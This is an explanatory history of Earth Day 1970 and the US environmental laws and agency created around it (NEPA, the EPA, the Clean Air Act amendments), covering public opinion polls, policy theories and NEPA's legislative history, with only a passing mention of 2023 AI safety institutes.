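# Earth Day 1970 and the US environmental institutions created around it, compared with the AI safety institutes of 2023

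## Federal pollution policy before 1970 and the events of 1969 to 1972

In 1970 the United States set up most of the system it still uses to control pollution. On 1 January President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects before starting them. Earth Day followed on 22 April, with rallies and teach-ins that drew 20 million people by *Time* magazine's estimate. On 2 December the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened and took over most federal work on pollution. On 31 December Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that called for national air quality standards and far cleaner cars.

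Public attention to pollution fell back within a few years, but the two laws and the agency that politicians had created in one year of high attention remained. The question of why they lasted has come up again since November 2023, when governments began to announce AI safety institutes (bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks) during another rise in public concern.

Political scientists call this kind of attention salience, meaning how much the public and politicians care about an issue at a given time. They usually measure it by polls or news coverage. The index of *The New York Times* is a crude measure of the environment's salience. According to *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (Layzer and Rinfret, 2019), the index had no heading for the environment in 1955. The heading had two citations under it in 1965 and eighty-six paragraphs by 1970.

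### What it means for an institution to last

An institution can exist legally and do nothing, so "outlast" needs more than one measure. Legal existence, the easiest to check, means that the body or law is still in force. Capacity means that the body still has the money, staff and expertise to do its work. Output means that it still sets rules, enforces them or publishes findings.

Suppose Congress creates a Bureau of Well Water with 300 staff and orders it to test rural wells and publish the results every year. Twelve years later the statute is still in force, and the bureau has an office and an acting director. But Congress has cut its budget every year, the chemists have left for better jobs, and the four remaining staff have published no test results for five years. The bureau still exists in law, but it has lost its capacity and its output.

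A bureau's capacity and output do not always fall together. A director can order a fully staffed bureau to stop publishing. A bureau that loses its chemists in the spring may still issue reports they finished in the winter, so for a while it will seem more capable than it is.

### Pollution law before 1970

For most of American history, towns and states were responsible for controlling pollution. Chicago and Cincinnati passed smoke ordinances in 1881, and by 1912 twenty-three of the twenty-eight cities with more than 200,000 people had similar laws, but these did little to clean the air. Towns could do nothing about dirty water from upstream, and they risked losing industry if they regulated it. Gary, Indiana, which U.S. Steel had founded and built, passed no air pollution ordinance until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby, because everyone in Gary understood that it could shift production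 to a mill elsewhere. A member of the Chamber of Commerce explained that the industry preferred local laws "because that's where we can get at it". The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body that studied relations between Washington, the states and the cities, retells the Gary case in *Protecting the Environment* (1981) to explain why the mayors' and counties' associations became early supporters of national pollution laws. A single national standard would keep cities from undercutting one another.

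Congress took up pollution control slowly, with repeated assurances to the states. Its Water Pollution Control Act of 1948 offered research, technical help and a small loan program, and declared that controlling water pollution was primarily the states' responsibility. The Air Pollution Control Act of 1955 similarly provided about $5 million a year for research, training and grants. The Senate committee behind it stressed that the bill did not attempt to impose standards of purity.

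Enforcement arrived in 1956, in a clause of a new water law that few members of Congress noticed because they were busy quarrelling over sewage grants. The procedure explains a good deal about why so little happened:

1. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) called a conference of the state agencies responsible for a polluted interstate river.
2. If they had not acted after six months, the Secretary of HEW could call a public hearing, which could recommend remedies.
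3. The polluters then had a "reasonable time", again at least six months, to comply.
4. Only after that could HEW ask the Justice Department to sue, and only if the state consented.

In 1961 Congress extended the procedure to all navigable waters and dropped the need for consent where pollution from one state harmed people in another. Federal officials still had to prove that harm. The Public Health Service, the part of HEW that investigated cases, gave this work low priority. It also argued against receiving any enforcement powers over air pollution, because it saw itself as a research organization and feared damaging its good relations with state agencies.

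The laws of the 1960s strengthened the federal role but left the states with the main responsibility for controlling pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1963 let the Secretary of HEW publish nonbinding air quality criteria and intervene where a state could not deal with its own pollution. The Water Quality Act of 1965 required each state to set standards for its interstate waters, with federal standards to apply if a state did not. Under the similar Air Quality Act of 1967, HEW had to designate air quality regions and publish criteria, the states then had to write standards and plans for meeting them, and the Secretary could go to court if a state failed to enforce its standards. President Lyndon Johnson had asked for national emission standards for major industries, but Edmund Muskie, the Democratic senator from Maine who led the Senate's work on pollution, thought the states should set them,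 and the final law left that job to the states.

New cars were the exception, because from 1965 HEW could set emission standards for them and enforce those standards without relying on the states. The car industry had come to accept this because it preferred one federal standard to fifty state ones.

By 1970 the Air Quality Act of 1967 had produced very little, which Layzer and Rinfret attribute to its lack of deadlines and penalties. HEW had designated fewer than a third of the metropolitan regions expected under the law, and no state had a complete set of standards for any pollutant. Twenty-one states had submitted implementation plans, but the federal government had approved none.

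Federal pollution work was spread over several departments. The Department of the Interior handled water pollution, which it had taken over from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) in 1966, while air pollution and solid waste stayed in HEW. The Department of Agriculture registered pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration (within HEW) limited their residues in food, and Interior studied their effects on fish and wildlife. In the message that accompanies *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* in the U.S. Code, Nixon wrote that these activities had "grown up piecemeal over the years".

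### From Santa Barbara to the Clean Water Act

The country's physical condition did not force a change in 1970. Some kinds of pollution were getting worse, but others were easing as cities banned garbage burning and households gave up coal. In 1969 two specialists in environmental politics, Richard Cooley and Geoffrey Wandesforde-Smith, reported that some in Washington were suggesting public concern about the "environmental crisis" had peaked. That same year, an oil spill fouled twenty miles of California beaches and a fire broke out on a river in Ohio.

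| Date | Event | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 1969 | A Union Oil well blows out off Santa Barbara, California | – |
| February 1969 | Senator Henry Jackson introduces the bill that becomes NEPA | Bill |
| June 1969 | The Cuyahoga River, thick with oil and chemicals, catches fire in Cleveland | – |
| December 1969 | The Ash Council, Nixon's advisory group on government organization, takes up the environmental programs | – |
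| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs NEPA | Statute |
| 10 February 1970 | Nixon sends Congress a message on the environment | – |
| 4 March 1970 | Muskie introduces a new air quality bill | Bill |
| 5 March 1970 | Nixon widens the role of the Council on Environmental Quality, which NEPA had created | Executive order |
| 22 April 1970 | Earth Day | – |
| 9 July 1970 | Nixon sends Congress his plan for the EPA | Reorganization plan |
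| 2 December 1970 | The EPA opens | Plan takes effect |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act amendments | Statute |
| 18 October 1972 | Congress overrides Nixon's veto of the water pollution amendments, now known as the Clean Water Act | Statute |

Accounts differ on when the EPA was founded. Some give 9 July, the day Nixon sent the plan. The EPA celebrates 2 December, when the Senate confirmed its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, who took the oath two days later.

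NEPA became law sixteen weeks before Earth Day. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations found that the bill had drawn little public interest and that the main fights were between congressional committees over jurisdiction. The Ash Council was already considering the pollution programs by December 1969, and Muskie had introduced his air bill seven weeks before Earth Day. Earth Day therefore started none of the three, though it could have affected the outcome of the last two. Muskie's March bill was a modest refinement of the 1967 law, and the statute Nixon signed in December 1970 was far tougher.

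### Policy windows and punctuated equilibrium

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political interest coincide, making change possible. The political scientist John Kingdon, who developed the idea in the 1980s, argued that the three usually develop separately. Officials know of many problems for which nobody has a workable plan, and experts have plans that no politician wants. When the three coincide, the people who already have a proposal get their way, because the window closes before anybody else can write one.

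The events of 1969 and 1970 fit this pattern well. The spill and the fire drew attention to the problem. Jackson's committee had published a report on a national environmental policy in 1968, and Muskie's subcommittee had worked on pollution bills for years, so proposals were already available. Muskie and Jackson both wanted the 1972 Democratic presidential nomination, and Nixon expected to face one of them, so all three wanted credit for environmental policy. Layzer and Rinfret treat Earth Day as opening the policy window. The dates suggest that the window was already open by the end of 1969 and that Earth Day widened it.

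Punctuated equilibrium, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of policy change, covers a longer period. The name comes from paleontology, where it describes species that stay much the same for ages and then change quickly. In politics, a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups typically runs an issue, helped by a shared view of what the issue is about. The circle responds to complaints with small adjustments, and the arrangement lasts for decades. Then someone persuades outsiders to see the issue differently. The issue gets more attention, presidents and party leaders get involved, each new participant draws in others, and policy changes more in two or three years than in the previous twenty. Afterwards a new circle forms, which also resists change.

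Pollution had been regarded as a local health nuisance, handled by state boards and the Public Health Service. Around 1970 it came to be seen as a national threat to the environment, and those agencies lost control of the issue. Twelve years before Baumgartner and Jones published their theory, the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations published a history that divided the period at the same point, with small changes from 1948 to 1968 and large ones from 1969 to 1972.

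Federal policy did change during the "equilibrium" before 1970, however. Between 1948 and 1966, federal support for water pollution control grew from a loan program of about $1 million a year to grants of $3.55 billion over five years, and the federal government gained some enforcement powers, having started with none. But until the burst around 1970, states still decided how clean the air and water had to be. The theory also implies that whatever emerges from a burst should be hard to change, for the same reasons the old arrangement was. This is a general reason to expect the institutions created in 1970 to last, though it does not explain why some bodies created in a burst disappear.

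### Statutes, executive orders and reorganization plans

Legal form may be part of the answer, because American law offers several ways to create or empower a public body, and some are much easier for a later government to reverse than others.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over his veto, as in October 1972. Undoing it takes another statute, so opponents normally need the House, the Senate and the White House at the same time, while defenders need only one of them. Nixon considered vetoing the Clean Air Act amendments because of what Muskie had added on cars, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty*. His aides persuaded him to sign and seek changes later, which meant going back to Congress. Congress can also leave a law on the books but stop funding its enforcement, which is how an agency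 comes to resemble the Bureau of Well Water.

An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to his own officials. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated to him, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. A President can issue an order quickly, and a later President can generally revoke it just as quickly. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power. Presidents reversed the policy on what federal contractors must tell their workers about unions in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each time within weeks of a change of party in the White House. Offices that exist only by presidential decision are vulnerable in the same way. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* states that a President may abolish an office that he established, but he cannot reorganize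 the executive branch in direct violation of an act of Congress.

Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan. Between 1932 and 1984, Congress repeatedly gave Presidents temporary power to move functions among agencies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), counts more than 100 plans in that period, most of which took effect. From 1949, a plan took effect unless either house voted it down, so Nixon needed no vote in favor of the EPA. His plan added sixty days to the ordinary waiting period, and the agency opened in December.

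Because a reorganization plan created the EPA, another plan could in principle have abolished it. Until 1977, when Congress barred such plans from abolishing enforcement functions or statutory programs, a President could propose to abolish an agency's functions by plan, and the proposal would take effect unless one house objected. On paper, then, the EPA began on weaker legal ground than NEPA or the Clean Air Act.

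That changed in the 1980s. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that a single house of Congress cannot change people's legal rights by its own vote. Every reorganization plan had taken effect under a similar procedure, and members of Congress worried that the plans might be invalid too. On 19 October 1984 Congress passed *Public Law 98-532* (1984), which "ratifies and affirms as law" each plan already carried out. Since then the EPA has had a basis in an act of Congress. The President's power to submit new plans expired at the end of that year, and Congress has not renewed it. Earlier plans had taken effect unless Congress voted against them, but the last version of the power, which no President used, required both houses to vote in favor.

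Bills introduced in both houses in February 2025 would revive that version through 2026 and widen it. A plan could abolish enforcement functions, statutory programs and independent regulatory agencies, all of which the expired law forbids. Congress would still have to approve the plan. A House committee voted on 25 March 2025 to send its bill forward, and by December the Congressional Research Service had recorded no further step.

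## How public concern rose and what Earth Day added

In 1965 the pollster George Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems the government should give most attention to in the next year or two. Seventeen percent chose reducing air and water pollution, which ranked ninth. When Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53 percent chose pollution, which ranked second, three points behind crime. The 36-point rise therefore includes whatever Earth Day itself contributed. Both figures appear in *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of opinion polls up to 1977 by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute.

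### Polls from 1965 to 1971

Another set of polls asked people almost every year whether air and water pollution in their own area was very or somewhat serious. Layzer and Rinfret reprint the results in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*:

| Year | Air pollution serious (%) | Water pollution serious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 28 | 35 |
| 1966 | 48 | 49 |
| 1967 | 53 | 52 |
| 1968 | 55 | 58 |
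| 1969 | no figure | no figure |
| 1970 | 69 | 74 |

More than half of the increase in concern about air pollution came before 1969. The share of people who thought their local air pollution was serious rose by 27 points between 1965 and 1968 and by another 14 by 1970. The biggest one-year jump, from 28 to 48 percent, came more than two years before the Santa Barbara oil spill.

In May 1969, pollsters asked people an open question about the most important problems in the United States, leaving aside Vietnam and foreign affairs, and 1 percent mentioned pollution or ecology. Two years later, 25 percent did. Only inflation and taxes, at 44 percent, ranked higher, and pollution had narrowly overtaken unemployment, drugs, race, poverty and crime.

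Direct questions about pollution measure concern, while asking people to name the country's problems measures something closer to salience. Someone can think the local river is filthy and still say "inflation" when asked what is wrong with the country. Concern about pollution had been growing for years before pollution became salient. The distinction also matters for what happened after 1970.

Hazel Erskine, who collected polls for the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, wrote in 1972 that alarm about the environment "sprang from nowhere to major proportions in a few short years". This fits the answers people volunteered, but it fits the yearly polls less well, since about half the public already called local pollution serious in 1966. Concern also seemed to come from nowhere partly because pollsters did not think pollution worth asking about before 1965. News coverage grew over the same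 years, as the index of *The New York Times* shows.

### Explanations for the rise

Prosperity is the explanation that covers the longest period. The share of adults with some college education rose from 13.4 percent in 1950 to 25.2 percent in 1974, and the historian Samuel Hays argued that once people had consumer goods, they began to want clean air and open country as well. This helps explain why so many people were receptive and why their concern lasted. But incomes and schooling rose steadily for twenty-five years, so they cannot by themselves account for public concern jumping from 1 to 25 percent in two years.

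Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), about the damage done by pesticides, spent thirty-one weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list and sold a million copies in its first two years, according to Harvard Gazette's *The culture of Earth Day* (2020). Nobody can measure its effect on public opinion, because no pollster was asking about pollution in 1962, but it certainly reached many of the students who turned out for Earth Day in 1970.

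The oil spill and river fire of 1969, the usual triggers in popular accounts, do not easily explain the rise in public concern. In the open-ended poll of May 1969, only three months after oil covered the beaches of Santa Barbara, one person in a hundred named pollution as an important national problem. The Cuyahoga had also caught fire before 1969, without any national consequence. The number of casualties does not explain the response either. In 1948 a toxic smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed 20 people and made almost 6,000 ill, 43 percent of the town. Another in New York in November 1962 probably caused eighty deaths. After these disasters Congress passed only the limited air laws of 1955 and 1963. Much stronger laws followed the accidents of 1969, which killed birds, seals and fish.

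Television may account for some of the difference, because an oil slick or a burning river makes better pictures than smog. The evidence is indirect. Resources for the Future's analysts thought that answers to open-ended poll questions tend to follow whatever dominates the press and television news, and pollution dropped out of those answers in the 1970s as coverage declined. Television also carried the Apollo 8 astronauts' photographs of the whole Earth from Christmas 1968. Environmentalists often credit these photographs with changing how people thought about the planet, though no poll isolates their effect.

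The other explanation, reframing, fits the timing best and does not depend on pollution getting worse. Adam Rome, a historian at the University at Buffalo who wrote a book on the first Earth Day, told the Harvard Gazette that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until around 1970. Until then, people campaigned separately against DDT, against smog, or to save a particular lake. Once they saw these as parts of one environmental crisis, every new spill or fish kill became evidence of the same crisis. Reframing may have affected the polls too, since a fisherman who disliked detergent foam and a mother who worried about soot could now give the same answer to a poll question.

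### Organizing Earth Day

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had tried repeatedly to make the environment a national priority since arriving in Washington in 1963, and had failed. In the fall of 1969 he promised to organize a nationwide environmental teach-in the following spring. Opponents of the Vietnam War had invented teach-ins a few years before, as campus events where supporters and critics of the war debated. Nelson thought the same method would suit an issue that most people had never discussed in public. Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, agreed to be co-chair, making the project bipartisan.

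Nelson hired Denis Hayes, a twenty-five-year-old Harvard graduate student, to run a small national office on a budget of $125,000. Hayes was the oldest of the paid staff. Nearly all of them had learned to organize in the civil rights, antiwar or feminist movements, and only one had any environmental experience, as Rome explained in an interview with Curwood (2026), *The History of Earth Day*. An advertising man who had dropped in to offer help came up with the name "Earth Day". The organizers chose 22 April because it was a Wednesday, when students would be on campus, and fell between spring break and final exams. The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and the other established conservation groups had little to do with Earth Day.

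The national office publicized the idea, printed a newsletter and sent out materials on request, but left the events to local organizers. They chose their own subjects and decided whether to hold a debate, a protest or a clean-up, and whether to let industry speak. In Albuquerque some 300 people marched behind a mariachi band through one of the city's poorest neighborhoods to a sewage plant. Hoboken residents put a coffin containing the names of polluted rivers into the Hudson. New York closed part of Fifth Avenue to cars. Companies also took part, and Reynolds Metal sent trucks to colleges in fourteen states to buy back used cans at two for a cent. Congress went into recess because about two-thirds of its members, from both parties, were giving Earth Day speeches.

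Rome counts 12,000 or 13,000 events. *Time*'s estimate of 20 million participants is much less certain, because nobody counted them. Writers who repeat it disagree on what share of the population it represents. The *Harvard Gazette* gives 10 percent, which is right for a population of about 203 million, while Rome has said an eighth, which would be 25 million people. The organizers claimed participation by 2,000 colleges, 10,000 schools and groups in 2,000 communities.

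If 20 million people took part in 12,000 events, the average event drew about 1,700. That is high for a clean-up but reasonable for a school or college assembly. *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) cites press reports from 1970 that about four in five high school and college students attended schools that held an event. So the 20 million probably includes many children who took part because their teachers did. In a 1973 national survey of 1,300 young adults, only 48 named a demonstration, protest, march or sit-in they had joined in 1970. Many who had picked up litter or listened to a lecture on Earth Day would not have thought of it as a demonstration, but the low number still suggests that the 20 million were not all marchers.

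### Rome's argument about the organizers

Rome thinks the most important people on Earth Day were the organizers and speakers, whom he numbers in the tens of thousands. Nelson did not try to control the events, so the organizers had to raise money, find speakers, deal with the mayor and decide what they themselves believed. Rome compares them to small-business owners rather than franchisees. Tens of thousands of people spoke in public about the environment for the first time. Many organizers gained skills and contacts, and some made the environment their life's work.

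People who took part in Earth Day also had ways to stay involved afterward. Newspapers assigned reporters to an environmental beat, universities started environmental studies programs, and activists opened ecology centers that ran some of the first recycling schemes. New groups formed to lobby in Washington and the state capitals. University at Buffalo (2020) quotes Rome's view that pressure from these local networks pushed politicians to pass the major laws of the next few years.

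The argument is persuasive about how a one-day event could have long effects, but most of the evidence for it is biographical. For example, Walt Pomeroy, a geology student at Albion College in Michigan, led a clean-up of the Kalamazoo River on Earth Day. He went on to found a confederation of more than 100 student environmental groups and later became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society. He traced his career to that day. But a student who volunteers to clean a river is already interested in rivers, and Hungerman and Moorthy, who tell his story, point out that he might have had much the same career without Earth Day. Similarly, people in towns with high turnout may already have cared about the environment.

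### Rain on 22 April 1970

Hungerman and Moorthy, two economists at the University of Notre Dame, got around this problem by using the weather. Rain on the day would have kept people at home, shortened the events and spoiled the local coverage, but it does not depend on local attitudes to environmentalists. If towns where it rained on 22 April 1970 still differed from the others ten or twenty years later, Earth Day would be the most likely reason.

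They estimated an equation of this form for each outcome:

*y = α + φr + βX + region + year + error*

Here *y* is the outcome in a given place and year, and *r* is the place's rainfall on 22 April 1970 minus its average for that date from 1968 to 1990. *X* stands for characteristics of the place, many of them from the 1970 census, and the region and year terms absorb differences between parts of the country and between years. The coefficient of interest, φ, is the difference that an additional unit of rain made to the outcome.

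The data on attitudes came from the General Social Survey, a national survey that regularly asked whether the country was spending too little, about the right amount or too much on the environment. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places where it had rained on Earth Day 1970 were less likely to favor more spending. The effect was clear among those who had been under twenty in 1970 but weak in the sample as a whole. Among the young, one standard deviation more rain, about four millimeters, was associated with a 0.08 standard deviation increase in opposition to environmental spending. One more millimeter of rain was associated with about the same change in opinion as being one year older.

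Places with more rain on Earth Day also had slightly more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades. Each standard deviation of rain was associated with an additional 0.115 parts per million, while levels generally fell by about 2.8 parts per million over the period. The difference was not statistically significant until five years after Earth Day, by which time many of the schoolchildren of 1970 were driving. As they had expected, Hungerman and Moorthy found no effect on ozone, sulfur dioxide or other pollutants that can drift in from hundreds of miles away. They also found more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the rainier places between 1980 and 1988.

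The main threat to this design is coincidence, since it depends on rainfall on a single day. Hungerman and Moorthy therefore ran the same regressions using rainfall on other days. Rain on other days in April 1970 generally did not predict the outcomes, and rain on 22 April consistently predicted them only in 1970. They also compared their estimates with the spread of results from Aprils between 1968 and 1990. The findings on opinion and births held up, but the carbon monoxide result was only marginally significant.

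The link between rain and turnout is the weakest part of the evidence. It rests largely on the 48 young people who remembered a demonstration in 1970, and the estimates change with the specification. The size of the carbon monoxide effect is also somewhat hard to believe. The economists calculate that if young drivers alone produced the 8 percent difference in 1975, Earth Day must have changed their emissions by about 30 percent. The evidence on attitudes is easier to accept, because the effect is small and appears in the age group that spent Earth Day at school.

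The method compares rainy places with dry ones, so even if every estimate is right, it can detect only local effects. Families in wet and dry counties saw the same television news, and Congress passed the same laws for both. The study gives good reason to think that Earth Day had a lasting effect on some young people, but it provides no evidence on whether Earth Day helped to create the EPA or the Clean Air Act amendments.

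### Earth Day and the politicians

Federal action on the environment began before Earth Day, so the dates only partly fit the popular account that 20 million people demonstrated and Washington responded. NEPA and the first work on the EPA came earlier, and Nixon had devoted nearly a third of his January 1970 State of the Union message to the environment. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations called the relationship between Earth Day and public opinion a "chicken and egg" dilemma. Much of the gain in the polls followed Earth Day, but the commission could not establish that one caused the other. The available surveys are too far apart to settle the question, since pollution rose from 1 percent of volunteered answers in May 1969 to 25 percent in May 1971, and Earth Day fell almost exactly midway between those dates.

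Earth Day more plausibly affected how far politicians were willing to go. It gave several hundred members of Congress a reason to commit publicly on the same day, while the air pollution bills were still in committee. Nixon and Muskie were already competing for the issue, and the size of the crowds gave both men more to gain from winning it.

The national staff stayed together afterwards as a lobbying group called Environmental Action. For the 1970 congressional elections, it named twelve incumbents with poor environmental records the "Dirty Dozen" and campaigned against them. Seven lost, most prominently George Fallon of Maryland, the Democratic chairman of the House Public Works Committee, whom Paul Sarbanes beat in the primary. Environmental Action had picked its targets partly because they looked beatable, so it can't take credit for all seven defeats. Both chambers had already passed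 clean air bills before the election, the House by 374 to 1 in June and the Senate, with a stricter bill, by 73 to 0 in September. But they were still negotiating the final text when the results came in, and members could remember a committee chairman's defeat when the water bill came up in the next Congress.

### The issue-attention cycle

Public attention did not stay where it was in 1970. The economist Anthony Downs saw this coming and used the environment as his main example of a general pattern. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of a domestic crisis mostly does not follow real conditions. It follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, which has five stages:

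1. In the pre-problem stage the problem exists and experts are worried about it, but the public is not paying attention.
2. Some dramatic event leads to alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, and people expect a solution.
3. People realize what significant progress would cost.
4. Intense public interest gradually declines.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

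In the 1970s the pollster Louis Harris regularly asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the President or Congress to do something about. The share who named pollution or ecology dropped sharply after 1970, and by 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment. Except for the occasional oil spill, the environment had not been prominent in the news since 1972.

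Public concern about pollution grew in the mid-1970s. When Harris asked directly about air pollution, 34 percent called it "very serious" in 1973 and 66 percent did in late 1976. For water pollution, the share rose from 40 to 67 percent. Both shares rose even though nearly six in ten people believed the country was making progress on both problems. In 1977, after years of heavy public spending, 47 percent still said the government was spending too little on the environment, while 11 percent said too much, up from 7 percent in 1973. Resources for the Future concluded that the environment had joined education and health among the public's lasting concerns.

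Downs's third stage, the discovery of costs, is harder to find in the polls. People's answers depended on what the pollster set against clean air:

- Higher prices and taxes put few people off. In 1977, 68 percent preferred to pay them and have less pollution, up from 60 percent in 1975.
- Jobs were a closer matter. Asked to choose between greatly reducing pollution and expanding production and employment, 42 percent chose production and jobs, 29 percent chose less pollution, and 18 percent said that both were important.
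- Energy split the public according to the wording. In the summer of 1977 people accepted weaker air pollution laws to produce more coal, by 48 to 41 percent, but by five to three they thought protecting the environment more important than producing more energy.

*Public opinion and pollution*, a survey of polls from the early 1970s, reports that Americans would pay for a clean environment through higher prices for polluting products but not through higher personal taxes. Very few wanted to give up the effort to clean up the environment.

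Some of the decline in attention may have come from a belief that the government was dealing with the problem, rather than from boredom or cost. People who believe this have less reason to name the problem when a pollster asks what the government should do. A later poll described in Resources for the Future's *The Public Speaks Again* found that 72 percent saw at least some progress on air and water pollution, up from 50 percent in 1972 and 59 percent in 1976 in roughly comparable polls. The public still did not consider the problems solved.

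Support stayed firm in the 1980s. In the surveys from 1977 to 1993 that Hungerman and Moorthy used, an average of 62 percent said the country was spending too little on the environment, compared with 47 percent in 1977. Public attention returned at the end of the decade, which fits Downs's fifth stage. In the hot summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about global warming, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska the following spring. In 1990, organizers held a national Earth Day for the first time in twenty years.

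Downs thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would almost always get more attention and effort afterwards than one the public had yet to discover. But Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that he left open whether governments act before or after the public discovers the costs. If the costs become clear first, enthusiasm may fade before anyone has passed a law. If the government acts first, it has already created agencies and programs, which "will not automatically self-destruct" when people lose interest. Congress had passed both the air and the water laws by October 1972, before the energy crisis and the recession of the mid-1970s made the costs a pressing question.

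To see whether this happens generally, Peters and Hogwood used the official manual of the federal government to record every creation, replacement and abolition of an organization from 1933 to mid-1982, 2,071 in all. Activity came in bursts, and the peaks fell in or just after periods of high public concern. In the policy areas that had peaked in the 1940s or the 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The environment had the most concentrated burst of any area, with 22 of its 33 changes in the 1970s and early 1980s and none before the 1960s. Their data end too soon after that peak to show what came next. Their counts also cover only the legal existence of organizations, not their capacity or output.

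## The National Environmental Policy Act and its enforcement by the courts, 1969 to 2026

NEPA attracted less notice when it began than the other two institutions that date from 1970. Its best-known requirement is the impact statement, a study that an agency must write before it starts a major project. The original act was about five printed pages long and put nobody in charge of enforcing it. Judges took on that job, and for more than fifty years Congress mostly let them. Congress amended the impact statement requirement in 2023 and again, far more heavily, in December 2026.

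### How the bill became law

John Dingell, a Democratic representative from Michigan, introduced a bill on 17 February 1969 to create a Council on Environmental Quality. Henry Jackson, the Democratic senator from Washington who chaired the Senate Interior Committee, introduced a similar bill the next day. Both men modeled their bills on the Employment Act of 1946, which made the federal government responsible for a stable economy, gave the President three economic advisers and required him to deliver an annual report. Their bills would have given him environmental advisers and required a report on the environment, but they did not require anyone to study a project before building it.

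Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist on leave from Indiana University to help Jackson, told a hearing on 16 April 1969 that a policy needed "an action-forcing, operational aspect", so that agencies could not simply endorse it and carry on as before. As Caldwell (1976) explained in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, the drafters knew that agencies would not willingly change their established programs. Witnesses had a recent example in the Santa Barbara oil well blowout. The government had given assurances beforehand that it had considered the environment and taken precautions against spills, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA — Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972).

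In *Reconsidering NEPA*, Daniels, Follett and Salzman (2021) used archives and interviews with participants to show that people in Washington had discussed devices like the impact statement for almost a decade before the act. In July 1968, at a meeting Jackson helped organize, Interior Secretary Stewart Udall proposed that every agency set up "environmental checkpoints" for its own work. Caldwell is usually credited with inventing the impact statement, in one version while watching the sun set over Hong Kong harbor, but his exchange with Jackson at the 1969 hearing more or less followed a script.

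After the hearing, Jackson's committee added a declaration of national policy and a clause requiring officials to make a "finding" about the environmental effects of their actions. Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Public Works Committee, told Jackson that the new text should have its own hearings. Muskie ran that committee's pollution subcommittee, and Jackson feared that Muskie's scrutiny would sink the bill. So Jackson told the majority leader that the bill would have minor effects and got it onto the list of routine business. On 10 July 1969 the Senate passed it by voice vote in a few minutes, with at most seven senators present. Jackson then put a statement in the record calling it the most significant measure on natural resources that Congress had ever considered.

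On 23 September the House voted 372 to 15 for its own version, which did not require impact statements. Muskie had a rival bill, mainly about oil spills, that would have created a separate environmental office under the President. He thought agencies and companies changed their behavior when a law set standards and somebody enforced them, and he expected little from a general policy.

The two Senate committees reached a bargain on 8 October. The Congressional Record shows that Muskie asked for a recorded vote on it so that the Senate's negotiators would have to support the agreed text in conference with the House. He reshaped his proposed office to complement Jackson's Council, and the "finding" became a "detailed statement". The Senate agreed to the final version on 20 December and the House on 23 December, and Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970.

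Historians still disagree over who deserves credit for the detailed statement. A history of the act from the Clinton White House says it came from Jackson, after contentious hearings on a proposed dam above the Grand Canyon. Daniels and colleagues credit Muskie and the staff of the Public Works Committee, and they believe NEPA would have been a trivial law without the rivalry between the two senators. They are convincing about the wording, because the Senate had already passed Jackson's bill without it. Their belief that the law would otherwise have been trivial is harder to accept in full, because the judges of 1971 might also have enforced the "finding" that Jackson's bill required.

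The administration opposed the bill at first. In May 1969 Nixon had set up an Environmental Quality Council of cabinet members, and officials told Congress that it made the one Jackson proposed unnecessary. Russell Train, then in the Interior Department, considered Nixon's council ineffective and helped change the White House's mind. In his memoir, quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, Train recalled that one of his main arguments was that the bill would pass overwhelmingly anyway.

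Hardly anyone involved in passing the National Environmental Policy Act foresaw its effects. Nixon, in a letter to Jackson, called it the Council on Environmental Quality bill. John Whitaker, his environmental adviser, remembered thinking it "almost a policy statement and without teeth". A congressional aide later said that Congress would not have passed the law if it had known what it would do. Industry had no reason to fight a law that looked harmless, and by the time its effects were clear, opponents needed a new act of Congress to repeal it.

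### What section 102(2)(C) requires

The requirement works in four steps:

1. A federal agency proposes legislation or another "major" federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". This covers what the government builds or pays for itself, and also private projects that need a federal permit.
2. The responsible official prepares a detailed statement on five subjects: the environmental impact of the action, the harmful effects that nobody can avoid if it goes ahead, the alternatives, the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any resources the action would commit irreversibly.
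3. Before completing the statement, the official must consult every federal agency that has legal authority over the effects in question or special expertise in them, and obtain its comments.
4. The statement, with the comments of federal, state and local environmental agencies, goes to the President, the Council and the public. It also accompanies the proposal through the agency's own review.

The most important part of this scheme is the discussion of alternatives. An official who has to describe another route for a highway, or the option of not building it, has to explain why the chosen route is better.

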